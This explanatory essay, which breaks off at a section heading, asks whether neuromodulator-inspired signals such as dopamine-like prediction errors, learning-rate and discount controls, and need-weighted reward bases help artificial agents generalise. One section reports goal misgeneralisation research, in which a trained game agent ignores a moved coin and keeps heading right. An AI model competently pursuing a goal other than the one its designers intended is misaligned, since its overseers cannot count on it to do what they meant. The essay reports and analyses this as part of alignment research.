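# Can brain-inspired neuromodulation give artificial agents learning signals that generalise across contexts?

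## Neuromodulators, learning signals and what it means to generalise

Small groups of neurons release chemicals called neuromodulators, the best known being dopamine and serotonin, which change the way many other neurons respond or learn. Since the 1990s neuroscientists have used terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error in pursuit of rewards, to describe some of their effects. Several researchers now want to build signals modelled on neuromodulators into artificial agents. Mei, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues (2025) hope this will help with catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose an old skill while it trains on a new one, in *Improving the adaptive and continuous learning capabilities of artificial neural networks*. The larger hope is that an agent would carry more of what it learns, or of how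 it learns, from one situation into others. Critics answer that such signals mean different things in different places, so a general-purpose learner cannot rely on them.

Neuromodulators could supply a learner with several different things, and "generalise" has at least three meanings, so two people can seem to disagree when they are answering different questions.

### How neuromodulators differ from fast transmission

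Fast communication between neurons happens at synapses, where one cell nearly touches another, and involves only those two cells. When an electrical pulse reaches the end of the sending neuron, small packets release a transmitter chemical into the gap. Receptors tens of nanometres away then open channels that let charged particles through. *Mechanisms of neuromodulatory volume transmission* (Özçete, Banerjee and Kaeser, 2024) gives the duration of the whole process as about one millisecond.

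Neuromodulators mostly work by volume transmission. The chemical leaves release sites that usually face no particular target cell, diffuses through the fluid between cells, and acts on nearby cells that carry a receptor for it. Those receptors typically start a chain of reactions inside the cell instead of opening a channel directly, so the effects last longer. *Impact of distinct neurotransmitter release modes on neuronal signaling* (Zhang, Monteggia and Kavalali, 2025) gives a timescale of seconds to minutes or more, compared with a few milliseconds at most for the fastest synaptic release. Neuromodulators largely change how the receiving cell responds to its ordinary inputs, or how easily its connections strengthen and weaken.

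Dopamine spreads unevenly. According to Özçete and colleagues, its concentration is very high where a packet bursts open and probably falls to a tiny fraction of that within a few milliseconds and a few thousandths of a millimetre. But dopamine fibres branch so densely that they fill roughly 3% of the striatum, a deep brain structure that helps select actions, and when many dopamine neurons fire together, the clouds of dopamine they release overlap and reach many cells.

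Four neuromodulators come up again and again in this literature:

- Dopamine comes mainly from two neighbouring areas of the midbrain, and researchers link it above all to reward and motivation.
- Serotonin comes from the raphe nuclei in the brainstem. Its associations include mood and the willingness to wait for a delayed reward.
- Acetylcholine reaches the cortex from the base of the forebrain and supports attention and the forming of new memories.
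- Noradrenaline (norepinephrine in American usage) comes from a small brainstem nucleus, the locus coeruleus, and has to do with alertness and with adjusting to unexpected change.

### Rewards, values and prediction errors

In reinforcement learning, an agent in some state takes an action, moves to another state and receives a number called the reward. The reward function determines this number for each outcome, and in an engineered system a designer usually writes that function. The agent's policy is its learned mapping from states to actions.

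Rewards alone are a poor guide because they often arrive late. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) uses the example of a rat in a maze. A wrong turn may have no consequence until the rat reaches a dead end many steps later, when it has no obvious way to tell which turn was the mistake. A value function addresses this problem. It is a learned estimate, V, of how much future reward follows from each state. A discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight, so a reward one step further off counts γ times as much and a reward two steps further off counts γ² times as much. A junction one step from the cheese gives no reward itself but has a high value, so a rat with accurate value estimates can notice a bad turn as soon as it makes it.

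The reward prediction error measures how much better or worse things went than the value function predicted:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(\text{next}) - V(\text{now})$$

Here δ (delta) is the error, r is the reward on this step, V(now) is the value the agent assigned to the state it is leaving, and V(next) is the value of the state it has reached. Suppose the rat walks from one junction to another and finds no food, so r = 0. Let γ = 0.9, V(next) = 10 and V(now) = 8. Then δ = 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 8 = 1. The error is positive even though the rat found no food, because the new junction is more promising than the old estimate implied. The agent then adds a fraction of the error to V(now). With a learning rate of 0.1, V(now) becomes 8 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.1.

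If the rat makes the same move again and V(next) is still 10, the error is 0.9 and the estimate rises to 8.19. With more repetitions the estimate approaches 9, where the error is zero and the estimate stops changing. The same δ can also train the policy by making an action more likely after a positive error and less likely after a negative one.

### The dopamine recordings

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced this way of learning, the temporal difference method, in the early 1980s, drawing partly on animal experiments. In one experiment, a rat first learns that a light predicts food. The experimenter then adds a sound to the light, and the rat learns nothing about the sound. Psychologists call this blocking. The light already predicts the food, so there is no prediction error to learn from.

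Separately, Wolfram Schultz had been recording single dopamine neurons in alert monkeys. In one task, a small light came on, the monkey touched a lever, and a drop of fruit juice followed. Before the monkey had learned the task, most of the neurons fired a short burst when the juice arrived. After several days of training, the burst came when the light turned on and no longer when the juice arrived. On trials where the juice failed to come, firing dropped well below its resting rate when the juice was due. Between 55% and 80% of the dopamine neurons responded in this way.

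The 1997 paper matched these results to the formula. Before training, the animal does not predict the juice, so r makes δ positive. After training, the unexpected light raises the value of the situation, so δ is positive when the light appears. When the juice comes, r matches the prediction already in V(now), so δ is zero. If the juice is omitted, r is zero while V(now) is still high, so δ is negative. Schultz and colleagues also trained a simulated learner on two cues followed by a reward, and over repeated trials its error signal moved from the reward to the earlier cue.

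Recordings that resemble a formula do not show that an animal learns from the signal, but a later experiment gave better evidence that it does. In that experiment, described in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026), Steinberg and colleagues used light to switch on dopamine neurons in rats during a blocking procedure. The rats then learned about the cue that blocking would normally have prevented them from learning about. Dudhabhate and Costa rank the similarity between dopamine signals and prediction errors among the most replicated findings in neuroscience, though they also describe dopamine signals that do not fit the classic account.

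### The three-factor rule

A prediction error is a single value, but a brain has a vast number of connections, so something has to determine which connections the error should change.

Donald Hebb proposed that a synapse changes when the neurons on both sides of it are active together. This rule has two factors, the activity of each neuron, and neither shows whether the change was useful. *Neuromodulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity, and Theory of Three-Factor Learning Rules* (Frémaux and Gerstner, 2016) illustrates this problem with an animal that turns left in a T-shaped maze. Cells that represent its location fire together with cells that represent "turn left", but whether that pairing should be strengthened depends on whether there is food round the corner, which the animal finds out only later.

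Three-factor rules solve both problems by leaving a temporary mark at the synapse and waiting for a further signal. Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues (2018), in *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales*, write the rule in two lines, which without their neuron labels are:

$$\frac{de}{dt} = \eta\, f(x)\, g(y) - \frac{e}{\tau} \qquad\qquad \frac{dw}{dt} = e \cdot M(t)$$

Here, w is the strength of the connection and e is the mark, or eligibility trace. The activity of the sending neuron is x and the state of the receiving neuron is y; the functions f and g convert these into contributions to the trace. The learning rate is η, and τ is the time the trace takes to fade. The rates at which the trace and the strength change over time, t, are de/dt and dw/dt. M(t) is the third factor, a modulating signal such as a pulse of dopamine.

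Suppose one synapse has a trace of 0.5 and another has none. If the third factor, M, is 1, the first synapse strengthens at a rate of 0.5 and the second does not change, although the same signal reaches both. If M is −1, the first weakens at that rate, and if M is 0, neither changes. The third factor therefore controls the speed and direction of learning, while the traces determine which synapses change. Gerstner and colleagues review experiments in the striatum, cortex and hippocampus that support traces lasting for seconds, long enough to connect an action with a slightly delayed result.

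The simplest version sends the same M to every neuron. Other versions let each neuron respond to the broadcast in its own way, or compute a separate M for each neuron. The last of these includes backpropagation, the standard method for training artificial networks, which computes an error for each unit. Backpropagation needs precisely tuned feedback wiring, which a broadcast does not.

### What a neuromodulator might supply

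Nothing in the rule dictates what M has to be, and proposals for artificial agents fill the gap differently.

The third factor could be a reward, a number that is high whenever food arrives, expected or not. It could also be a prediction error, which dopamine carries in the 1997 account and which *SpikeAEC*, a controller for mobile robots, uses in the component that learns values. The difference matters when moving a signal between learners because a prediction error, unlike a reward, depends on what the particular learner expected as well as on the outcome. If V(now) had been 9 in the worked example, the same walk between the same junctions would have produced an error of zero.

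A neuromodulator might instead control a learning setting, a number that governs learning but is not learned by the same process. OIST's *Chapter 9. Meta-Learning*, a teaching text from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, describes Kenji Doya's 2002 proposal, the best known of this kind. Doya kept dopamine as the prediction error and matched serotonin to the discount factor, acetylcholine to the learning rate, and noradrenaline to the inverse temperature, which sets how strongly an agent favours the action it currently rates best over trying something else. A discount factor of 0.9 suits goals about ten steps away, and 0.99 suits goals about a hundred away. A learning rate of 0.1 averages over roughly the last ten experiences. None of these settings specifies what is good or bad for the agent.

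The remaining possibility is a gate, which lets connections change only in some places or at some moments. Frémaux and Gerstner give the example of a network that has learned to recognise apples and is then shown its first banana. If connections changed every time the neurons they link were active together, new memories would soon overwrite old ones. A novelty signal that allows change only when something unfamiliar appears would protect the memory of apples while the network stores the banana.

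These roles overlap. For example, setting the learning rate to zero in one part of a network is equivalent to closing a gate there. Frémaux and Gerstner also caution that chemicals and roles need not match one to one. A single pulse of dopamine could signal both reward and novelty.

### Three senses of "generalise"

To generalise is to keep working when the context changes, where context means whatever differs while the learner stays the same. The three senses of generalisation differ in what changes and in what should carry over.

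In one sense, generalising means that the values an agent has learned remain usable when its needs or goals change. Schultz and colleagues noted in 1997 that dopamine neurons responded alike to a morsel of apple and a drop of juice, and warned that an animal learning from such an undifferentiated signal might learn to approach food when it was thirsty. If an agent adds different rewards into one total, a value of 8 could stand for eight units of food, eight of water or any mixture, and the agent cannot recover the parts from the total. One proposed remedy is to keep a separate value function for each type of reward, a "reward basis", and to weight each by current need.

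In another sense of generalisation, the task changes while the learning rule stays fixed. The agent may have to learn the new task from scratch, but it should learn well without anyone retuning the rule. For example, a learning rate of 0.1 chosen for surroundings that change slowly would leave the agent averaging over mostly outdated experience in a task where the best action switches every three attempts. Mei and colleagues distinguish the related ideas of transfer learning, which applies knowledge from one task to another, and meta-learning, which trains a system over many tasks so that the learning process itself improves. A neuromodulated rule generalises in this sense only if it works on tasks that its designers did not use to tune it.

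The last sense of generalisation is whether an agent still pursues the goal its designers intended when it enters a new situation. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the right-hand end, still getting past obstacles skilfully. The reward function was correct throughout, but going right had always led to the coin during training, so the agent never had to distinguish the two goals. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the result.

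Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, worry about this kind of failure because the agent remains competent. An agent whose skills break down in a new place may cause an accident, but Langosco and colleagues point out that one that keeps its skills and has the wrong goal can use them to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes. Improving the reward function may not solve the problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes goal misspecification, where the stated goal is an imperfect stand-in for the intended one, from goal misgeneralisation, where the system draws the wrong general lesson from its training. The wrong lesson can also be stable. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 small agents to seek coloured shapes in mazes, then offered them pairs of objects in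 276 new combinations. A simple ranking of the objects, fitted to part of each agent's choices, predicted which object it would favour in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Preferences from a first stage of training also persisted after a second stage with a different goal. These are toy agents, but large AI systems also go through several stages of training. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) treat alignment itself as a generalisation problem. In their approach, designers break their intention into many separate requirements, train the system on some, and test it on others it has not seen. They leave open how to choose requirements that capture what people want.

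## The case for neuromodulators as general controls on learning

Most learning algorithms have settings that somebody has to choose, and a good choice for one task can be a poor one for the next. *Metalearning, Neuromodulation and Emotion* (Doya, 1999) gave this as the reason most learning robots worked only in laboratories, where an expert could tune them by trial and error. Even very simple animals adjust to unfamiliar surroundings without such help. Doya inferred that brains must have a way to adjust their own learning settings, and thought the neuromodulators were likely candidates because they reach almost the whole brain.

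Doya's 2002 proposal gave dopamine, serotonin, noradrenaline and acetylcholine one role each in controlling learning, and the case for transfer is that these roles aren't specific to one task. A signal that raises the learning rate can help wherever old experience has gone out of date, whether the learner is a rat looking for food or a program playing a video game, while a signal that means "food on the left" helps in only one maze. On this view, neuromodulators control how an agent learns to reach the goal set by its reward function.

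### What each control does

Dopamine can serve any task because it signals the prediction error, which compares every outcome with what the agent expected. The other three neuromodulators control learning settings.

Acetylcholine controls the learning rate. Schweighofer and Doya (2003), in *Meta-learning in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a small rate makes learning slow and a large one makes the estimates oscillate. The best rate also changes over time. Doya (2008), in *Modulators of decision making*, states that in a constant environment the ideal learner starts with a high rate and lowers it in inverse proportion to the number of experiences so far, which amounts to averaging them all equally. In a changing environment, the rate should depend on how long past experience stays valid.

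Noradrenaline controls the inverse temperature, β, which sets how random the agent's choices are. If Q(a) is the estimated value of action a, the agent picks it with probability

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q(b)}}$$

where the sum runs over all the available actions. Take two actions with estimated values of 2 and 1. At β = 0 the agent picks each half the time. At β = 1 it picks the better one 73% of the time, and at β = 5 more than 99% of the time. A low β suits the early stages, when the estimates are poor and the agent still has to find out what works.

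Serotonin controls the discount factor, γ. Schweighofer and Doya give several reasons why an agent should not always look as far ahead as possible. An animal has to eat before it starves, and a robot has to recharge before its battery runs out. Discounting at 0.95 per step is equivalent to counting all rewards in full while facing a 5% chance of death at every step. Long forecasts are also unreliable in unpredictable surroundings, and values become harder to learn as γ approaches 1. The right setting also depends on the learner. Doya gives the example of a good surfer, who can plan manoeuvres ahead on a wave that would knock a novice over.

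Any agent that learns from rewards has to settle how far ahead to look, how much weight to give the latest experience and how often to try something new, so the same controls could serve any task. According to Doya, the values for these controls depend on the task and the environment, so they do not transfer, but a rule for choosing them might, such as "raise the learning rate when the surroundings change".

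The proposal is less certain about which chemical controls which setting. *ZenBrain* (2026), a memory system for AI agents, has four channels named after the same chemicals, but there noradrenaline sets the learning rate and dopamine drives exploration. Doya has also revised the scheme. Laboratory studies have since found that serotonin's effects differ between brain areas, and *Serotonergic modulation of cognitive computations* (Doya, Miyazaki and Miyazaki, 2021) proposes that serotonin signals how much time and resource an animal has available. More time would then call for slower learning, more exploration and a longer horizon, so serotonin would change several settings at once. Engineers can still give an artificial agent a separate control for each setting, but the revision weakens the idea that evolution has already tested that arrangement.

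### How a discount factor changes a choice

Suppose an agent stands at a junction where one route gives 3 points after one step and the other gives 10 points after ten steps. With a discount factor of γ per step, the routes are worth 3γ and 10γ¹⁰.

| Discount factor | 3 points after one step | 10 points after ten steps | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.40 | 1.07 | short |
| 0.95 | 2.85 | 5.99 | long |

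The choice flips at a γ of about 0.875. Raising this single parameter makes the agent more patient, and it would do the same in a different maze or game.

The example also makes the distinction between how to learn and what to do less clear. The reward function is identical in both rows, yet the two agents end up in different places. A signal that can change γ can therefore change which outcome the agent pursues, but only among outcomes that the reward function already rewards.

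Raising γ also doesn't update the values the agent has already stored. An agent trained at γ = 0.8 has learned that the first position on the long route, nine steps from the prize, is worth 10 × 0.8⁹ = 1.34. At γ = 0.95 the correct value is 6.30, but the agent still uses 1.34. At the junction it therefore computes 0.95 × 1.34 = 1.28 for the long route against 2.85 for the short one, and takes the short one. With ordinary prediction-error updates, even at a learning rate of 1, it would have to walk the long route five times before the estimate overtook 2.85, and until then its estimates favour the short one.

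Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018) encountered this problem in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, where their agent adjusted its own discount factor while learning to play 57 Atari video games. With the factor fixed at 0.995, the agent's median score was 211.9% of a human player's. The median was 183% when the agent adjusted the factor but its network received no information about the current value, and 267.9% when the network received that value as an extra input. With this input, the network learns a family of value functions, one for each discount factor, so the agent can change the factor without waiting for old value estimates to adjust. This makes the learning problem somewhat harder, and it helps only for discount factors close to those used in training.

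### A network that modulates another network

Recent proposals replace Doya's handful of numbers with a second network. In the position paper *Neurotransmitters as a Missing Dimension in Artificial Neural Networks*, Li, Milling and colleagues (2026) argue that most training reduces learning to lowering a single error score with the same update rule everywhere. They propose a base network that does the task and a modulator network that controls how the base network learns and processes information. The modulator's output depends on the base network's weights, activity and training progress.

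Their global signal changes how much each task counts:

$$L = \sum_T f(s_T, T)\, L_T$$

Here L_T is the error on task T, f is the importance that the modulator gives to the task, and L is the total error that training tries to reduce. The other three signals act on individual connections. They modify the ordinary update, in which a weight w moves by the learning rate σ times the gradient ∇L, the rate at which the error changes with that weight:

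$$\text{weight:}\quad w' = f_w(s)\,(w - \sigma \nabla L)$$

$$\text{route:}\quad w' = w - \sigma\, \mathbf{1}_p\, \nabla L$$

$$\text{learning rate:}\quad w' = w - \sigma f_l(s)\, \nabla L$$

Here w′ is the new weight, **1**ₚ is 1 if the connection lies on the currently active path p and 0 otherwise, and f_w and f_l are multipliers that the modulator produces. For a weight of 2, a learning rate of 0.1 and a gradient of 1, the ordinary update gives 1.9. A weight signal f_w of 0.9 gives 1.71, and a learning-rate signal f_l of 0.5 gives 1.95. A connection off the active path stays at 2.

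Li and colleagues describe a signal that keeps important weights stable while others change, but their weight equation doesn't quite do this because f_w multiplies the whole weight, not only the update. With a gradient of zero and f_w = 0.9, a weight of 2 still shrinks to 1.8. This allows forgetting, which they also value, but protecting a memory depends on the route and learning-rate equations, which can reduce the update to zero.

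Li and colleagues call the framework a conceptual draft and report no experiments. They list the evidence that the idea still needs:

- tests on vision, audio and language tasks, including large real-world datasets, to establish whether the benefits are consistent
- answers about how many signals are enough, how they interact, and when each should switch on or off
- measures that go beyond accuracy, such as the time a network takes to learn and how stable it remains
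- ways to look inside a modulated network and check that the signals have their intended effects

Other researchers have trained and tested modulator networks. The position paper contributes the common format, which leaves the functions f almost entirely unspecified.

### Three gains in a maze

Dario Fumarola and Jin Tan Ruan of Amazon Web Services built something much smaller. The agent of Fumarola and Ruan (2025), in *Mood Swings*, has three adjustable numbers, or gains, which sit outside the network. They call each combination of gains a "mood". The agent itself is a standard actor-critic, meaning that one part (the critic) learns the value function and another (the actor) learns the policy. On every step of training, the algorithm does the following:

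1. It subtracts a penalty from the reward, equal to a serotonin-like risk gain times a danger signal. In the maze, the danger signal is 1/(1 + d), where d is the distance to the nearest dangerous ghost. With a risk gain of 1, a pellet worth 1 point is worth only 0.5 when a ghost is one step away.
2. It computes the prediction error from this reduced reward.
3. It multiplies the error by a dopamine-like gain.
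4. It uses the enlarged or shrunken error to update both critic and actor, and adds a term, weighted by a second serotonin-like gain, that pushes the actor towards more varied choices.

When the dopamine gain is 1 and both serotonin gains are 0, the method is ordinary reinforcement learning. Fumarola and Ruan tried 36 combinations of gains in a maze game modelled on Pac-Man, training five agents from scratch on each combination for 50,000 episodes. Agents gained 1 point per pellet and lost 100 for touching a dangerous ghost, which also ended the game. They also trained agents in MiniHack rooms, small dungeon layouts with a prize worth 100 points, floor spikes, and lava that killed the agent at once.

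| Gains (dopamine, variety, risk) | Maze score | Maze collisions | MiniHack score | MiniHack deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning (1, 0, 0) | 134 | 2.1% | 94 | 4.1% |
| High dopamine (4, 0, 0) | 155 | 4.2% | 116 | 12.3% |
| High serotonin (1, 0.05, 1) | 124 | 0.7% | 85 | 1.3% |
| Both high (4, 0.05, 1) | 142 | 1.8% | 105 | 4.9% |

A high dopamine gain raised the agent's score but led to more accidents, while a high serotonin gain lowered both. Across all 36 combinations in the maze, score and collision rate rose together, with a rank correlation of 0.91. However, the agent with both gains high scored better than ordinary learning and had slightly fewer collisions. In MiniHack, the same combination also scored better but died somewhat more often.

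Fumarola and Ruan take the similar pattern in both games as evidence that the gains transfer without further tuning. The effects had the same direction in both games but different sizes. High dopamine doubled accidents in the maze and tripled them in MiniHack, so an operator who chose the setting for its 4.2% accident rate in one game would have badly misjudged the risk in the other. The trained agent did not transfer either, because each combination needed a new round of training. The designers also had to write the danger signal by hand for each game, as a distance to a ghost in one and a yes-or-no flag for lava and spikes in the other.

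Most of the agent's caution came from that signal. In *Mood Manifolds*, the fuller paper on the same agent, Fumarola and Ruan switched on one serotonin term at a time. The risk penalty alone cut maze collisions from 2.1% to 0.7%, while the variety term alone left them about the same, at 2.5%. But the risk penalty specifies what the agent should avoid by changing the reward, so it belongs with the reward function and is the term least like Doya's settings.

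The paper also describes an agent trained with high dopamine that switched to the cautious gains 100 steps into an episode. Within tens of steps it kept further from the ghosts, with no change to its weights. It is hard to see how the published algorithm could produce this, because all three gains act on learning updates, and there are none when the weights are fixed. Fumarola and Ruan label the plotted traces "illustrative".

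Other versions of the work address the gap. *Knobs of the Mind* (2025), a set of conference slides, freezes a trained network and applies the exploration gain as a temperature when the agent picks its actions. It reports a higher reward (0.87 against 0.81) than constrained policy optimisation, a standard method for safe reinforcement learning, but more than twice the collision rate (0.025 against 0.011). The slides also acknowledge that freezing the network caps performance. Another version of *Mood Manifolds* describes training a single policy with the settings as an input, as Xu and colleagues did for the discount factor.

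### Who sets the gains when the context changes?

A set of controls generalises only if something detects that the context has changed and adjusts them. If an engineer does this, the agent still depends on hand-tuning, as it did in Doya's laboratory in 1999. For the frozen network, Fumarola and Ruan use an automatic search that tries random gains, models how well each combination performs, and then samples where the model's predictions are least certain. The search took 230 episodes to reach 96% of the performance of hand-tuned gains. That is far fewer than 50,000 episodes of training, but the agent has to play through those episodes with untested gains, some of which presumably make it act recklessly, and has to do so again after the next change.

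Schweighofer and Doya had already proposed a continuous form of this search. Their algorithm adds small random disturbances to the learning rate, inverse temperature and discount factor, and when reward goes up, it moves each setting in the direction of its disturbance. It found suitable values in a simulated decision task and a control task, in both fixed and changing environments. But it also added five new parameters, and Schweighofer and Doya ask whether another algorithm would have to tune them.

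The more promising answer is to compute the settings from quantities that any learner can measure. Lee, Liebana Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation*, use two kinds of uncertainty, following a theory by Angela Yu and Peter Dayan. Expected uncertainty is the ordinary variability of outcomes in a familiar context. Unexpected uncertainty is the extra surprise that appears when the context has changed. Their agent consists of several learners working in parallel. It estimates the first kind, A, from the spread of rewards, and the second, E, from how much the learners disagree. It then sets

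$$\alpha = \frac{E}{E + A} \qquad\qquad \beta = \frac{1}{\langle E \rangle}$$

where α is the learning rate and ⟨E⟩ is the average disagreement over the available actions. Just after a change the learners might disagree a lot, say E = 3 with A = 1. The learning rate is then 0.75 and β is 0.33, so the agent learns fast and chooses almost at random. Once they agree again, at E = 0.1, the learning rate drops to 0.09 and β rises to 10.

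Lee and colleagues tested this on five simulated slot machines whose payouts occasionally changed without warning. Over 210 runs, their agent lost more than two standard methods just after each change, while it explored, but it finished each context ahead of them and lost less in total. Versions given the true uncertainties did better still, so some of the agent's remaining losses come from errors in estimating uncertainty.

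Lee and colleagues' formula for the learning rate generalises better across reward scales than their formula for β. If a new game gives ten times as many points for everything, the variances E and A both grow a hundredfold, and the learning rate, which is a ratio, stays the same. But β falls a hundredfold while the values it multiplies grow only tenfold, so the agent's choices become much more random for no good reason. Lee and colleagues offer the formulas as a first-order example, and their test would not have exposed this problem because it kept average rewards between −5 and 5. They also leave out serotonin because neuroscience has no agreed theory of what drives its level, so the discount factor has no rule.

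Performance is another quantity that exists in every task. Njaradi, Latham and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning Rate Schedule for Balancing Effort and Performance*, suppose that fast learning costs effort and derive the learning rate that gives the best balance over a whole period of learning:

$$\mu(t) = \sqrt{\frac{P(T) - P(t)}{c}}$$

P(t) is performance now, P(T) is the performance the agent will reach by the end, and c is the penalty on effort. If c is 1 and the agent expects to end at 0.9, the best learning rate is 0.63 when performance is 0.5 and 0.2 when it is 0.86, so the agent learns fast at first and then slows down. The formula contains nothing specific to a task or a network, and in tests that included recognising handwritten digits it scored higher, after subtracting the effort penalty, than the best fixed rate. It requires the agent to know how well it will eventually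 do. Njaradi and colleagues suggest that an agent could estimate this by recalling similar learning episodes, and the formula still beat the best fixed rate when the estimate was off by up to 20%. An agent in a truly new context has no similar episodes to recall, so its error could be much larger.

The best-developed method for adjusting the discount factor is the one Xu and colleagues used. Their agent updates itself under its current γ, checks how well the updated version does on the next stretch of play, and shifts γ in whichever direction would have improved the result. The check has its own discount factor, which the designers fix. *Debiasing Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning by Learning the Outer Value Function* (2022) describes how the check can go wrong. In a task that rewarded patience, agents of this type never raised their discount factor and stayed short-sighted. The problem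 of outdated values had recurred in the check, which relied on values learned under the wrong discount factor. Learning a second value function specifically for the check solved this.

Brains may divide the work in a similar way. In the model from *Dorsal anterior cingulate-brainstem ensemble as a reinforcement meta-learner*, an area of the frontal cortex passes information about the statistics of the environment to the locus coeruleus, the source of noradrenaline. The locus coeruleus then selects the learning rate.

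### What Adam and learning-rate schedules already do

Standard training methods already adjust step sizes. A learning-rate schedule changes the step size during training according to a preset plan, for example by lowering it along a smooth curve. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, gives every weight its own step size. It keeps running averages of each weight's recent gradients and of their squares, and divides the first average by the square root of the second. A weight with a steady gradient of 0.01 therefore moves by the same amount as one with a steady gradient of 0.04.

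Li and colleagues accept the resemblance but say the adjustments respond to different things. Adam responds to gradient statistics and a schedule responds to elapsed time, whereas a modulator could respond to the agent's situation. This difference is real in principle, but their "state" includes the progress of training, so Adam is close to a special case of their learning-rate equation with a narrow state. How much the wider state would add is still an open question, and answering it would require comparing a modulator with a well-tuned Adam and schedule on the same tasks.

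Adam, which Fumarola and Ruan used to train their agents, can also cancel a modulator's effect. With the serotonin terms at zero, a dopamine gain of 4 multiplies every gradient by 4 throughout training, and Adam divides the 4 back out. They also limited the size of each update, which could let the gain have some effect, but it is not obvious why it should raise the maze score from 134 to 155. The gain has a clearer effect when the variety term is present, because it changes the balance between the dopamine and variety terms. A dopamine gain of 4 with a variety gain of 0.05 pushes the actor in the same direction as a dopamine gain of 1 with a variety gain of 0.0125. A gain that changed during training would also have an effect for a while, because with their settings Adam's running average of squared gradients takes on the order of a thousand updates to adjust.

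Adam and the usual learning-rate schedules do not adjust the discount factor or the randomness of choice. Engineers often set the discount factor by hand and change the randomness on a fixed schedule, but Schweighofer and Doya noted in 2003 that such schedules cannot cope with a changing environment. A modulator has the most room to add something in these two settings, but Lee and colleagues found no usable biological theory for the discount factor.

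## The case for several reward signals weighted by current need

Doya's controls change how an agent learns but not its reward function. An animal's reward function changes several times a day, because food is worth much more to it when it is hungry than when it is full. Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024) propose in *Reward Bases* that animals cope by learning about each type of reward separately and weighting the results by current need. An agent built this way could carry its learning over to a new need or goal without starting again. An experiment with rats and very salty water best shows why a brain might need such a mechanism.

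### The salt lever

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained 12 rats with metal levers that slid out of the wall. One lever signalled a squirt of sugar solution into the rat's mouth, and another signalled a squirt of salt solution three times as salty as seawater. The squirts came regardless of what the rat did. The rats learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever, but they turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

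After at least 50 pairings of each lever with its taste, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the brain's signals of severe salt shortage. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009) explains that this state is useful to experimenters because it is new to laboratory animals, which eat plenty of salt and almost never run short of it. The next day the levers appeared again, without any squirts. The rats went to the salt lever the first time they saw it, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it over 1,000% more than on any earlier day. They treated the sugar lever as before and still ignored a third lever that had never signalled anything.

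The rats did not taste the salt again until later that day, when their facial reactions showed that they liked it. Five days later, when their salt levels were back to normal, the lever had lost most of its attraction. When the rats first approached the lever, they had only ever found this solution disgusting, so they could not have learned its new value from experience.

### Why one learned value is not enough

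Suppose a learner stores a single value for each lever, 5 for sugar and −8 for salt. A salt shortage then makes the salt solution worth +8, but the stored value stays at −8 until the learner tastes the solution. The first taste gives a prediction error of 8 − (−8) = 16, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the value rises to −6.4. It takes 7 tastings for the value to become positive and 16 for it to pass the sugar lever's 5, whereas the rats needed none. A learner that could choose whether to taste the salt would do even worse, because a value of −8 gives it no reason to try.

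Making the reward depend on need does not solve the problem. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that rats' dopamine neurons fell below their resting activity when the animals tasted salt under normal conditions, but after salt depletion responded to it with larger peaks than to sugar. The dopamine signal therefore follows the body's state, but because it arrives with the taste, it cannot teach an animal about salt it has not yet tasted.

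Another option is to treat the body's state as part of the situation, so that "at the salt lever, short of salt" has its own value. These rats would have no learned value for that situation, because they had never been in it. Millidge and colleagues add that this approach multiplies the number of situations to learn about, especially when needs vary continuously.

The 2009 model adjusts a cue's learned value to the body's current state when the animal sees the cue. It adds log κ to the learned value, where κ is 1 in the state the animal trained in and grows with need. A learned value of −2 stays at −2 when κ is 1 and becomes +1 when log κ is 3. But if the same κ applied to every cue, the sugar lever would have become more attractive by the same amount as the salt lever, and it did not. The adjustment has to be specific to salt, so the animal must have learned which lever goes with which type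 of reward.

### How Reward Bases works

The model of Millidge and colleagues stores that information as a separate value function for each type of reward. It starts by writing the total reward in a state x as a weighted sum:

$$r(x) = \sum_i m_i\, r_i(x)$$

Here rᵢ is the amount of reward of type i, such as food or salt, and mᵢ is the need weight for that type. Each type, or reward basis, has its own prediction error, which trains its own value function:

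$$\delta_i = r_i(x) + \gamma V_i(x') - V_i(x) \qquad\qquad V_i(x) \leftarrow V_i(x) + \alpha\,\delta_i$$

The next state is x′, and α is the learning rate. Need weights do not appear in these two equations. They enter only when the animal has to judge how good a state is:

$$V(x) = \sum_i m_i V_i(x)$$

In the lever example, the salt basis records how much salt to expect, whether or not the rat wants it. Suppose its value for the salt lever is 4. When the rat has enough salt, the need weight is −2, so the lever is worth 4 × (−2) = −8. When the rat runs short, the weight becomes +2 and the lever is worth +8, more than the sugar lever at 5. The stored 4 stays the same, so the rat can prefer the salt lever without first tasting salt in its new state.

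The weights need not come from experience either. Millidge and colleagues suggest making each weight proportional to the gap between the body's ideal level and its current level. The weight for salt is then negative when the body has too much and positive when it has too little, even if it has never been short of salt before. This requires the rat to have kept track of salt while it had no use for it, so the model assumes that evolution built in a salt basis because salt matters for survival.

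It makes a big difference whether need weights the rewards during learning or the learned values when they are added together. An earlier model with several value functions multiplies each reward by need during learning and then adds the values unweighted. This gives the same totals as long as needs stay constant. But the model would have stored −8 for the salt lever, and a salt-deprived rat would keep using that value until it tasted the solution.

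### Why the values add up
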